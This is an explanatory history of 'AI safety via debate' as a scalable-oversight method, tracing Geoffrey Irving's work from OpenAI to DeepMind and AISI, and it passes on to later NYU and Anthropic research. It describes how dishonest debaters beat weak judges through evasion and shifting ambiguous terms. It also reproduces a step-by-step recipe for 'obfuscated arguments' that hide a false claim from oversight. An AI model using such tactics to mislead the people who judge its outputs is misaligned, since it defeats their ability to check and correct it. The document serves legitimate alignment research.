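# AI safety via debate and the researchers who took it from OpenAI to DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute

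## What is AI safety via debate, and who has worked on it where?

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which one won. The judge is a human or a model standing in for one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI. Irving, the first author, kept working on debate at DeepMind, then at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025), and then at Resolution, a nonprofit he cofounded in 2026 that studies how to align superintelligent AI.

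### The supervision problem

Much of AI training relies on people to tell a system what they want. On easy tasks, a person demonstrates and the system imitates. When a task is too hard for the person to do but they can still recognise success, the system learns from their judgments instead. Irving's example in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019) was gymnastics, which he is bad at, though he can recognise a graceful flip.

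Training an AI on human judgments can go wrong when people can no longer tell a good result from a bad one. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that accompanied the paper, gives as examples an agent working inside a computer-security system and an agent coordinating a large set of industrial robots. An answer may also contain a flaw too subtle for people to notice, and if they reward such answers, training produces more of them.

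A second AI system could point out the flaw to a person who would never have found it but may well understand it once shown. But the objection may be wrong and need an answer, which may be flawed too. Irving and his co-authors extended this exchange of objections and answers to its natural limit, a debate. Researchers now class the method as *scalable oversight*, the general name for ways of supervising AI systems on tasks that humans cannot judge unaided.

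### How a debate runs

The simplest version of the 2018 protocol has five parts.

1. Both debaters see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, under an instruction such as "pick the debater who said the most useful true thing".
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is *zero-sum*), so each has an incentive only to win.

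The debaters learn by *self-play*, in which copies of one system play each other and adjust to their wins and losses, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did with Go and chess. The debates are meant to supply the right reward during training. After that, the system can answer a user's question without a debate, stopping at step 2. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI to run debate experiments with people, concluded in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that a transcript in which one side appears to win is evidence for that side's answer only if the opponent played well and raised the criticisms that mattered.

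The paper's running example is the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through has conceded. The full case for an answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows only the one path that two strong opponents both consider decisive. Similarly, an amateur learns which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game to the end and counting the score.

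Debate differs from a courtroom in two ways. The debaters are not assigned sides, so both may defend the same answer, and neither is rewarded for deception as such. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points to win, however many the opponent made. Without that rule, a short exchange could not stand in for the whole tree of possible arguments.

### Why honesty might win

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treated this as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hoped that both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could at equilibrium, when neither can do better by changing strategy alone. In those settings, they also hoped that ordinary training would find this equilibrium and that the resulting systems would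 be about as capable as ones trained with no safety measures.

The claim rests on the intuition that a lie has to fit with everything around it. OpenAI built a website where two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue over which it is. The judge cannot see the photograph, but each player may reveal a single pixel. Suppose Alice, who is honest, marks a small rectangle and says its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob has to invent something, so he says it is a blade of grass with a dog behind it. Alice points out that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle. They narrow the argument until revealing one pixel settles it. When OpenAI's staff played the game informally, the honest side tended to win, so they usually limited how fast the judge could ask questions to give the liar a chance. That is encouraging, but these were friendly games about a simple fact, with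 no formal results.

Irving and colleagues also listed ten reasons for worry. Judges may stick to what they already believed, a bias psychologists have measured in how people assess arguments. A debate follows a single strand of evidence, but some conclusions depend on weighing many strands together. Training could also cycle. After both debaters become honest, they could lose the ability to catch lies because they never encounter any, and then one could start lying again and win for a while. Keeping a pool of older opponents sometimes prevents this.

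The most obvious objection to debate is that rewarding a machine for being convincing could train it to deceive. *AI safety via debate* acknowledges this concern but argues that the natural fix, rewarding both debaters for seeming honest, would make things worse. The debaters could then collude on a consistent pair of lies, and neither would have a reason to expose the other. The paper adds that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, already produces agents that exploit flaws in their reward functions.

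### The analogy with complexity theory

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. In the formal model, a program $H$ takes the place of the human judge. It runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Polynomial time is the usual formal stand-in for "feasible". The class P consists of the yes-or-no questions that such a program can answer alone.

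Now let an AI system hand the program a piece of evidence $x$ to check. For a question $q$ the answer is yes if some $x$ exists that makes $H(q, x)$ accept. This extends the judge's reach to NP, the class of problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to verify, as with a filled-in sudoku. Add an opponent who replies with $y$, and the first debater wins only with an $x$ that survives every possible reply:

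$$\exists x\, \forall y.\; H(q, x, y)$$

Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. PSPACE includes the problem of playing Go perfectly when the number of moves is capped. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, though nearly all complexity theorists believe it is.

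Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can settle a hard question. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below $2^{100}$, a range too large for any judge to search, and how many of them are in the lower half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob names that half. Alice splits it in the same way, Bob again names a false part, and after a hundred halvings they disagree about a single number. The judge, who until then has only had to add and subtract, tests whether that number is prime. If Alice's counts are all true, Bob has no false count to name.

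This result depends on generous assumptions. Irving and colleagues assumed debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge with limited power who makes no errors, and the theorem covers only optimal play. In the prime example, Alice has to know the true count before the debate starts. The best method they cite takes on the order of $2^{n/2}$ steps for numbers of $n$ bits, which is about a quadrillion at 100 bits and infeasible at 1,000. So a real debater may be honest and still unable to find the truth or defend it. Irving recalled in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that OpenAI's later experiments with human debaters got stuck on a related problem, in which false arguments were so tangled that neither side could find the flaw.

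The halving trick also checks a long simulation, provided that each step follows from the last with no randomness. If the steps involve noise, a dishonest debater can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the end result is wildly improbable. The authors knew of no natural protocol for that case and left the problem open. They called the comparison an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They concluded from it that a judge's weakness need not limit what a well-supervised system can do.

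### The image experiment

Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue, so the paper's one machine experiment used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues let the debaters see more than the judge, as a substitute for thinking better than the judge. They trained a small neural network as the judge, teaching it to name a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels, and then held it fixed. Both debaters saw the full image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one pixel each until the judge had seen four or six. The judge then picked whichever of the two claimed digits fitted the visible pixels better.

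In the main version, the liar had to name its false digit before the first move. The experimenters tried all nine wrong digits for every image and counted a win for the honest side only if it beat every one. In a harder version, the liar did not have to commit to a digit and won whenever the judge's best guess was wrong.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar free to adapt | Debate, liar commits in advance |
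|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped the judge in every column, but the commitment accounted for most of the gain. With four pixels, it raised the gain from 11.5 percentage points to 37. When the honest side moved first against a liar free to adapt, it won 51.0% of four-pixel games, barely more than random pixels achieve. That fits the theory, in which a debate can stay short because each side declares its position and cannot change it later. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because the rules let debaters reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest side could not show a black spot where an 8 would have had ink.

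These percentages support only a narrow conclusion. The debaters' moves came from a search program, not trained systems, and it simulated 10,000 continuations before each move with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore gives evidence about whether honesty has the advantage under strong play, but not about whether self-play training would produce such play. The debaters also couldn't lie about the pixels they revealed, whereas any statement in a verbal debate can be false.

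### Irving's posts

Debate came out of an attempt to understand *iterated amplification*, an earlier method of Paul Christiano's. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, an AI system answers them, and the system is trained on the combined answer. Irving and colleagues expected the two methods to have similar power in theory, but amplification relies on a person to think of the right subquestions, while in debate an adversary looks for the weak points.

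Irving came to AI safety from other fields. According to LawZero's short biography *Geoffrey Irving*, he worked in computational physics and geometry, including at the film studios Pixar and Weta Digital, and then at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, where he co-led a project on proving theorems with neural networks.

Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 and officially started at AISI in April 2024, according to his *Reflections on AISI*. *Why I joined AISI*, also by Irving, gives the same starting month. AISI's chair, Hogarth, had announced the appointment on 5 February 2024 in his *Third progress report* (2024). Irving was a cofounder of Resolution by the end of June 2026, when Reed interviewed him for 80,000 Hours.

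The earlier dates are less certain. Perrigo writes in a *TIME* profile that Irving spent eight years in industry before AISI, which implies a start at about the end of 2015. Irving gave an OpenAI address on the 2018 paper, and slides from his talk *Safety at OpenAI* (2019) place him there on 24 April 2019. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) puts his time at OpenAI at two years, so he probably left by the middle of 2020. A bibliography, *Geoffrey Irving*, lists him as a co-author of a 2021 paper on Gopher, a DeepMind language model. By July 2022 he was leading DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, and in AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022) he said that debate was "still very much the agenda".

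| Organisation | Post | Dates | Basis for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | Co-led the N2Formal theorem-proving project | About the end of 2015 to before May 2018 | Inference from Perrigo and the 2018 paper |
| OpenAI | Member of technical staff; led the Reflection Team | By May 2018 to between April 2019 and mid-2020 | The 2018 paper; Irving's slides; UKTN for the length of stay |
| DeepMind | Led the Scalable Alignment Team | By 2021 to December 2023 | Bibliography for the start; Irving's *Reflections* for the end |
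| AISI | Research Director, later Chief Scientist | April 2024 to 2026 | Irving, in both of his essays |
| Resolution | Cofounder and chief scientist | From June 2026 | Reed's interview |

### Five measures of survival

A research agenda is a linked set of problems, methods and planned results that a researcher or group pursues over years. One part can lapse while another flourishes, so there is no single answer to whether debate survived the move. It is also much easier to establish what followed each move than what the move caused, because there is one main case with few comparisons, and no one can observe what would have happened to debate if Irving had stayed at OpenAI.

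Five measures distinguish the different senses in which debate research can survive: publications, staff, funding, progress on known problems, and use in practice. Publications are the easiest to count, but they are also the easiest to misread because a paper may report work from its author's previous job. Staff are people who spend their working time on debate. If an organisation still has such people after the founder leaves, it has kept more than its past papers. Funding covers the salaries, grants and computing time committed to debate, and is an earlier signal than papers.

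Irving and colleagues ended their 2018 paper with a list of future work. The list is a useful baseline for progress because researchers can publish many papers on debate and still leave most of it undone. They wanted theory that doesn't assume unlimited debaters and faultless judges, and experiments with human judges on moral questions where those judges are biased. They also asked for machine-learning games that come closer to human judging, natural-language debates with real people, and studies of how debate combines with other safety methods.

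Debate counts as used in practice if a developer uses it to train or check its deployed models. No developer had done this in 2018, when debate had been tried only in one game with handwritten digits and some informal rounds about whether an image showed a cat or a dog.

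## What did the debate team at OpenAI find, and where did it get stuck?

Language models were still too weak to argue, so OpenAI's researchers tested debate on people. Two people who understood a physics question argued over the answer, one honestly and one dishonestly, and a judge who knew little physics had to work out who was honest. The dishonest debater kept finding ways to win, and the researchers rewrote the rules after each one. They made progress this way until they met a kind of false argument that no rule seemed to stop.

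### The Reflection team and its open problems

In his April 2019 talk, Irving described OpenAI's safety work as divided among four subteams. Clarity tried to interpret what neural networks compute, Foresight studied how networks scale, and Robustness studied what could still go wrong if a system trained on the right objective. Reflection, which Irving led, tried to learn what people want by asking them questions. It particularly wanted answers they would still endorse after thinking them over. Its work included both debate and iterated amplification.

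Much of the talk dealt with ways debate might fail. Irving and Christiano guessed that debate could align systems far stronger than the judge, but only if the judge's reasoning and morality were above some threshold. Below it, debate would get nowhere or end in disaster. Irving felt that humans are close to this threshold, and he offered a possible explanation for what would otherwise be an odd coincidence. Life evolved slowly for about four billion years, and then humans took over the world in 70,000. If they did so as soon as their reasoning crossed some threshold, and debate has a similar one, people today would be only a little above it.

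He called the threshold "mostly an educated guess", and his attempts to model it mathematically had not satisfied him. He proposed measuring the margin experimentally. Researchers would take questions with known answers, reward a successful lie more than a successful truth, and raise the difference until the honest side started to lose.

Another problem was how much a judge should infer from a debater's failure to find a counterexample. Suppose Alice claims that there are no black swans and argues that Bob would have found one if there were. Bob replies that he can't find one but that this proves little. Alice wins the formal game because Bob has produced no counterexample, but her argument is only as good as Bob is at finding swans, and the judge may have no way to know how good that is. Bob can sometimes appeal to outside facts, such as that the world is big and swans are small, but Irving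 thought that in general no such argument exists. One remedy he considered was to let a debater search for $n$ steps and then for $2n$, and to learn from the longer search how much the shorter one tends to miss, though he noted that this works only at the margin.

Debate as first designed is also bad at averages. If the judge can check only the heights of individual people, a debate about average human height has to split the world's population in half about 33 times. Irving fixed this by adding chance. Alice says 1.6 metres, the protocol picks a person at random, and Alice loses points equal to the square of her error, which is 0.01 if the person is 1.5 metres tall. Her best move is to state the true mean. Irving had no satisfactory fix for intuitions, such as a forecast of rain based only on what past rainy days felt like. Ordinary deep learning uses such knowledge all the time, so a safety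 method that can't handle it would be at a disadvantage.

Irving also distrusted some of the mathematics that could have made debate look stronger. Complexity theorists had shown that a judge who questions a single all-powerful prover can already settle everything in PSPACE. With two provers who can't communicate, the judge can settle everything in NEXP, the class of questions where a "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most theorists believe it is larger. But both proofs work by translating the question into algebra over finite fields, and a system that plays Go well on ordinary boards would play badly on a board translated this way. Irving therefore wanted results that *relativise*, meaning they still hold when part of the problem is a black box that nobody can rewrite. The 2018 proof has this property because the debaters just play the game.

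### People in place of machines

If debate depends on its human judge, researchers can study the judge before AI systems are ready to debate. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), published two months before the talk, Irving and his OpenAI colleague Amanda Askell proposed replacing the AI debaters with people. They wanted to know whether the winning strategy for a given task and judge is honest. An experiment with randomly chosen debaters could not answer that, since honesty might win only because none of them had practised lying.

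Irving and Askell listed conditions for a useful debate task, some of which conflict. The experimenters must know the right answer, but the judge must find the wrong one plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, and neither should be able to write out a complete proof within the length limit. But the judge must also be able to check some facts, so a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw would not be useful. They hoped to find or train "superjudges", similar to the "superforecasters" studied by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who were amateurs with unusually accurate forecasts.

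OpenAI staff, including Christiano, had already tried a few debates among themselves on theoretical computer science. In one, on whether two complexity classes are probably equal, the lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In a later debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest side. Irving and Askell published the transcript as an illustration and warned readers not to treat it as data.

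When OpenAI announced the paper *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), it said it planned to hire social scientists to work on such experiments full time. Irving and Askell thought that aligning a very capable system might eventually take thousands or tens of thousands of people answering questions and judging debates. The project that followed was much smaller. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired, ran the debates. She had previously been research assistant to Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist.

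### Physics questions and a lay judge

In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described their previous six months of experiments. The group called itself Reflection-Humans, and its main researchers were Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving. At first it let debaters exchange free-text statements of up to 350 characters and showed the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. It planned to compare the workers' accuracy with how accurate they would have been with no information and after reading a single explanation, right or wrong.

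The workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still failed too often, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. The team then dropped the statistical comparison and set a higher standard, which required judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. If honesty has a systematic advantage, as the theory predicts, honest debaters should be able to meet that standard.

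Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but a firm grasp of concepts. One puzzle is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The debaters had to understand the answer, not just know it. The team gave up on a question about slinkies because neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation for what a slinky does, even though videos showed it clearly.

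The team repeatedly ran debates, looked for a tactic that let the dishonest side win, described it as precisely as possible, and changed the rules to block it. If a set of rules worked, the team planned to test it with harder questions and more determined liars, and perhaps to offer a bounty for breaking it. Most of the testing happened inside the group, which was quick but produced descriptions of tactics more than measured success rates. Barnes told Filan, the host of AXRP, that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what she had been doing.

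### How the rules changed

The first tactic was evasion. In free-text debates, a dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or reply with another question, and the judge soon lost track of which objections were still unresolved. In theory, debate works only if the honest debater can make the judge focus on the flaw in the other side's argument, and in these debates they often couldn't.

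The team responded by making the debate recursive. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters for the position and claims together. Each then objects to parts of the other's argument and decides which of the other's objections to concede and which to contest. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round. This repeats until nothing is in dispute or the debate reaches a set depth, and whoever wins the last, very narrow round wins the debate. Both sides move at the same time. Both have to build a case as well as attack one, because the team had seen honest debaters do worse when they only criticised.

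The narrower rounds showed that a debater could exploit ambiguous wording. In the iceberg debates, the dishonest side argued that when trapped air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If the opponent challenged the claim about displacement, the dishonest side used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice, which does displace more once the air has gone. If the opponent challenged the overflow, it used the term to mean the ice and the air together. Each claim was defensible on its own, and the character limit left the honest side too little room to explain the switch.

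*Cross-examination* deals with this by saving a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. The honest side can then attack whichever claim is false under the meaning the copy gives, or show the judge the contradiction if the copy's answers vary. Barnes told Filan that she had first tried to make debaters write down every claim they might need, but there were hopelessly many. The idea of questioning an earlier copy came from a conversation Christiano had with Chelsea Voss.

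In the formal model, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. The halving trick needs a statement of the computer's exact state at the midpoint. When a computation runs for $2^n$ steps and uses more memory than the judge can read, the liar can give a vague description instead. An enormous number of exact states may fit that description, some consistent with the first half of the computation and some with the second. Cross-examination lets the honest side ask a copy of the liar for any single bit of the state at any step. If the copy answers consistently, it has in effect committed itself to the entire computation, and the honest side can look for the wrong step. Barnes and colleagues reached NEXP using halving and repeated questions, without the finite fields that had deterred Irving from the older route.

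The argument assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows, which is plausible for two copies of one model. People can't be copied, so the team tried to reproduce the incentive by letting debaters go back to an earlier round when an answer surprised them, but this relied on good faith. The team also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, because a liar has to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own earlier copies, and all of them are the same model.

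Recursion created an incentive to stall. If chance decides who picks the next point of dispute, a liar can return to the same useless question on every turn, and a debate that never ends is nearly as bad as one the liar wins. Under the later rules, a debater has to give up a small part of their score to choose the next point. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is gives up points several times, then recovers them by reaching the mistake and winning. A liar who faces an honest argument can keep choosing, but it will find no mistake and so can't recover its points.

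The team's last big change was to replace wins and losses with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives debaters their best expected score when they state their real probability. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge simply rewards whoever turned out closer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Under a logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one if the claim is true and about 5.3 points less if it is false, so exaggerating loses about 0.09 points on average.

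The team also made smaller repairs. It let debaters object that a set of true claims gave a misleading picture, and defend that objection in a separate round. Judges now compared two answers to a question instead of ruling on whether a sentence was true, which is hard for a sentence such as "the king of France is bald". The team accepted as judges only people who scored five out of five on a critical reasoning test and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

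### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

While playing both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water, Barnes noticed a different kind of problem. She was confident that, ignoring friction, the water from both pipes must travel equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say where. Under the rules, an argument counts as correct if the opponent can't show a flaw in it.

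Barnes and colleagues called this the long computation problem and showed that it also breaks the method of counting primes by repeated halving. That method relies on the honest side always knowing which half contains the false count. Suppose the debaters know one large total exactly and can count small ranges, but can only estimate anything in between. The liar inflates the total slightly, estimates the two halves, and pads both equally until they add up. The honest side knows the total is wrong but has to guess which half to challenge. Each guess leaves about half of the remaining error in the half that nobody examines. By the time the range is small enough to count, the liar's figure for it is probably right.

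In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* gave the problem its present name, *obfuscated arguments*. They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors smaller than itself, and supports this with a standard test for primes and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says it has none, and supports this by picking some number $X$ and claiming that there is no factor below $X$ and none above it.

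At least one of those claims is false, and the honest debater knows it. But a debater who could reliably say which one, here and in each smaller range, could factor RSA-2048, which nobody knows how to do. The honest debater's best reply is that there must be a mistake somewhere, but the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof. If the judge checks a step in either argument, it will almost certainly be correct.

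Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate. It is far easier to check the proof that the test works for errors than to factor the number, so failing to find an error is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor, and the honest side might be able to convince the judge of that. But they worried that they could build similar arguments about ordinary physics, where the trick looks much less suspicious, and they gave a recipe for doing so.

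1. Start with the answer you have to defend, which may be false.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend each of those steps in the same way, and keep going.

The logic is easiest to see with a false conclusion $F$ and a statement $A$ that is as likely true as false. The debater claims $A$, and also claims that $A$ implies $F$. Exactly one of the two is wrong. If $A$ is true it can't imply something false, and if $A$ is false then the first claim fails. To defend $A$, the debater brings in another even-odds statement $B$ and claims

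$$B \Rightarrow A \quad\text{and}\quad (B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A.$$

Together these yield $A$. The debater defends the other claim in the same way with a third statement, $C$. Now there are four claims, one of them is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Every further level doubles the number of claims but still leaves only one false, so after ten levels a claim picked at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false.

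Barnes and Christiano wrote out arguments of this kind about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and they saw no easy way to find the flaws without checking every claim. A judge couldn't identify such arguments by their length, because honest ones grow long too. Two honest arguments had around 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out. The two sides' probabilities for the claims at the ends of the branches differed by at most about 100% against 96%. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement about physics to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

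### What a judge can still trust

Like the 2018 theorem, the extension to NEXP assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which nobody expected real systems to have. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a trained model's internal concepts would make up for this by letting it unpack only the relevant part of an argument far too large to write out. They now thought this too optimistic. If the debaters can only do polynomial-time computation, they wrote, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. This class is roughly NP with a checker who may toss coins, so the judge is again limited to questions whose answers come with a proof short enough to check.

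In practice, a debate can support an argument only if random probing would have exposed a fatal problem. If an argument has a million steps and one bad step ruins it, a judge who can check a thousand steps has a 0.1% chance of finding the bad one. If it takes at least 10,000 bad steps to ruin the argument, a thousand random checks will almost certainly find one whenever the argument fails. So an argument has to be small enough to search or robust enough to tolerate many errors. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither.

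This also weakens the case for holding a debate at all. Debate was attractive because two strong opponents would find the one step that mattered, which they can't do here. A developer who has the resources to check that many steps could instead have both systems write out their arguments in full, then check them with a model trained to imitate a human judge.

Experts may run into this limit early, because they can be justifiably sure of an answer and still be unable to prove it to a layperson. A physicist may know from long practice that one way of setting up a problem tends to go wrong. The reasoning becomes far longer when it is broken into steps a layperson can follow, and it no longer matches how the physicist thinks, so the physicist may miss an error in it. A model that has learned useful habits from data would have the same problem. Barnes told Filan that rule changes could deal with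 evasion and ambiguity, but that this problem needed a completely different approach. She and Christiano turned to ways of checking what a model has learned from its data, an approach called *imitative generalisation*.

### What was new in 2020

Irving had anticipated much of this. In 2018, he and his colleagues wrote that no practical system would play optimally, and asked whether a debater might include a hidden flaw that the other wouldn't point out. His 2019 talk came closer with the black swan problem, in which a counterexample exists, the opponent can't find it, and the judge doesn't know how to interpret the silence. Barnes and Christiano wrote that Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier. They claimed as new only the observation that a dishonest person, arguing in ordinary language, can often create such a situation on purpose and make it look like honest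 play. This made the problem a possible strategy for winning on almost any question, rather than just an occasional failure on hard ones.

In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that the problem "was found first in empirics". That fits the record if he meant the strategy, but the underlying weakness was already in his own slides. He had also moved further from the work by the end of 2020. He was one of the four main researchers on the first write-up, but the second lists only Barnes and Christiano as researchers and thanks him for comments on drafts.

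The evidence for the strategy is thin. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that it works. They had constructed some of these arguments, reviewed them and judged that a practised debater could produce more. When a reader of the 2020 post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". Barnes thought some of the mechanics arguments looked a bit fishy, but she doubted she would notice anything wrong in a field she didn't know, such as quantum physics.

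Later researchers have nevertheless taken the problem seriously. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes it as the primary failure mode for the claim that debate gives the right answers, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a new protocol to get around it. In 2026, Irving told 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution. He thought any method in which AI systems help supervise each other, including amplification, had a good chance of running into the same problem once the systems know more than people can check.

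## What happened to debate where Irving was not working on it?

Amodei, Askell, Christiano and Barnes also left OpenAI, and none of them made debate their main subject again. Without them, OpenAI developed AI critics, which keep only part of the original idea, and researchers at New York University (NYU) and the AI company Anthropic built a new debate programme based on the published papers.

### Where Irving's colleagues went

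Amodei cofounded Anthropic in 2021 and is its chief executive. Askell, Irving's coauthor on the 2019 paper about social scientists, also joined Anthropic and has worked mainly on the character and behaviour of its Claude models. Anthropic later employed people to study debate, but neither Amodei nor Askell led that work.

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, in 2021. There he looked for ways to find out what a model knows when nobody can check its answers. The OpenAI debates had run into much the same difficulty, but he no longer used debate to try to solve it. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Barnes led a team at the Alignment Research Center that tested AI systems for dangerous abilities, and in 2023 the team became a separate nonprofit, METR. Its evaluations measure what AI systems can do, which is a different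 problem from supervising their work.

They kept some contact with debate research. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk to other alignment researchers, Bowman (2023) described the programme he and his colleagues ran at NYU and Anthropic. His slides thanked Askell, Barnes, Christiano and Irving, among many others, for contributions or advice. Debate could therefore grow where none of its originators led the research, though the new group had more than published papers to draw on.

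### From debate to critique at OpenAI

The 2018 paper started from the idea that a second AI system can point out a flaw that a person would miss. OpenAI returned to this idea in 2022 with *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, in which William Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticise written summaries and gave the critiques to people looking for errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained similar critics to find bugs in code. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal review this work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). They write that the critiques helped people find flaws in both cases, but that the critics also reported problems that did not exist.

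The critic gets no reply in this arrangement, so the person has to judge alone whether an alleged bug is real. This process amounts to a debate that stops after the first objection, without the contest that was supposed to make honesty the best strategy.

Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but were better critics too. Debate can only work on more capable systems if their ability to criticise keeps up with their ability to hide mistakes.

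OpenAI came closer to a contest in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained a model, the prover, to write solutions to school maths problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The prover sometimes tried to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept and sometimes tried to slip wrong ones past it. The verifier then trained on both kinds.

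This game keeps debate's weak judge and a player who gains by deceiving it. But the verifier reads one solution at a time, with no opponent to point out errors. It also learns from problems with known answers, which debate is meant to do without. Elasky and colleagues point out that the game rewards reasoning that is easy to follow rather than true conclusions.

### The programme at NYU and Anthropic

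Bowman and Tamera Lanham, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote up his agenda in 2023. Bowman called it a "fork" of the older ideas and credited the 2018 debate paper, Barnes's work on obfuscated arguments, Irving and Askell's paper, and a related proposal by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger.

The basic set-up looks similar to the original. Each debater defends an assigned answer and earns a reward that depends on the judge's confidence in it. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) quotes the draft agenda's list of differences from the original.

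The most important difference is that Bowman and Lanham dropped the rules that had narrowed OpenAI's debates to a single disputed claim. Their debaters hold one continuous conversation, and the judge weighs all of it. The judge first trains extensively on questions with known answers, and the norms of good argument emerge as the judge and debaters learn from each other.

To deal with obfuscated arguments, the judge may also answer 50–50 when neither side has made a complete and convincing case, even if one side argued much better. Bowman was content for many debates to end this way, as long as the judge was right whenever a debate did reach a verdict.

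The drawback is that debate then works on fewer questions. Bowman said the approach doesn't work if the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. He acknowledged that the 2018 proposal was meant for such cases, but he thought it needed more theoretical work before anyone could implement it.

Bowman's version also relies less on the opponent. An audience member asked what would happen if both AIs missed the flaw in an argument about safety. Bowman replied that the judge had to check everything, and that a winning case would often be close to a proof, which could make debates very long and expensive. Another listener suggested that a dishonest debater would learn to hide its mistakes in the blind spots of human judgment. Bowman suspected that a careful judge would learn to recognize any given fallacy after being fooled by it often enough. He said that "none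 of this works" if some blind spots remain after all training.

Schmidt Futures, the US National Science Foundation, Samsung, Apple, Open Philanthropy and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative helped to fund the NYU side of the programme. By 2023, debate therefore had salaried researchers and funders who did not depend on where Irving worked.

### Short stories as a test

NYU's experiments began before Bowman and Lanham wrote up their agenda. The experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Bowman's group had designed QuALITY so that people can't reliably answer the questions by skimming.

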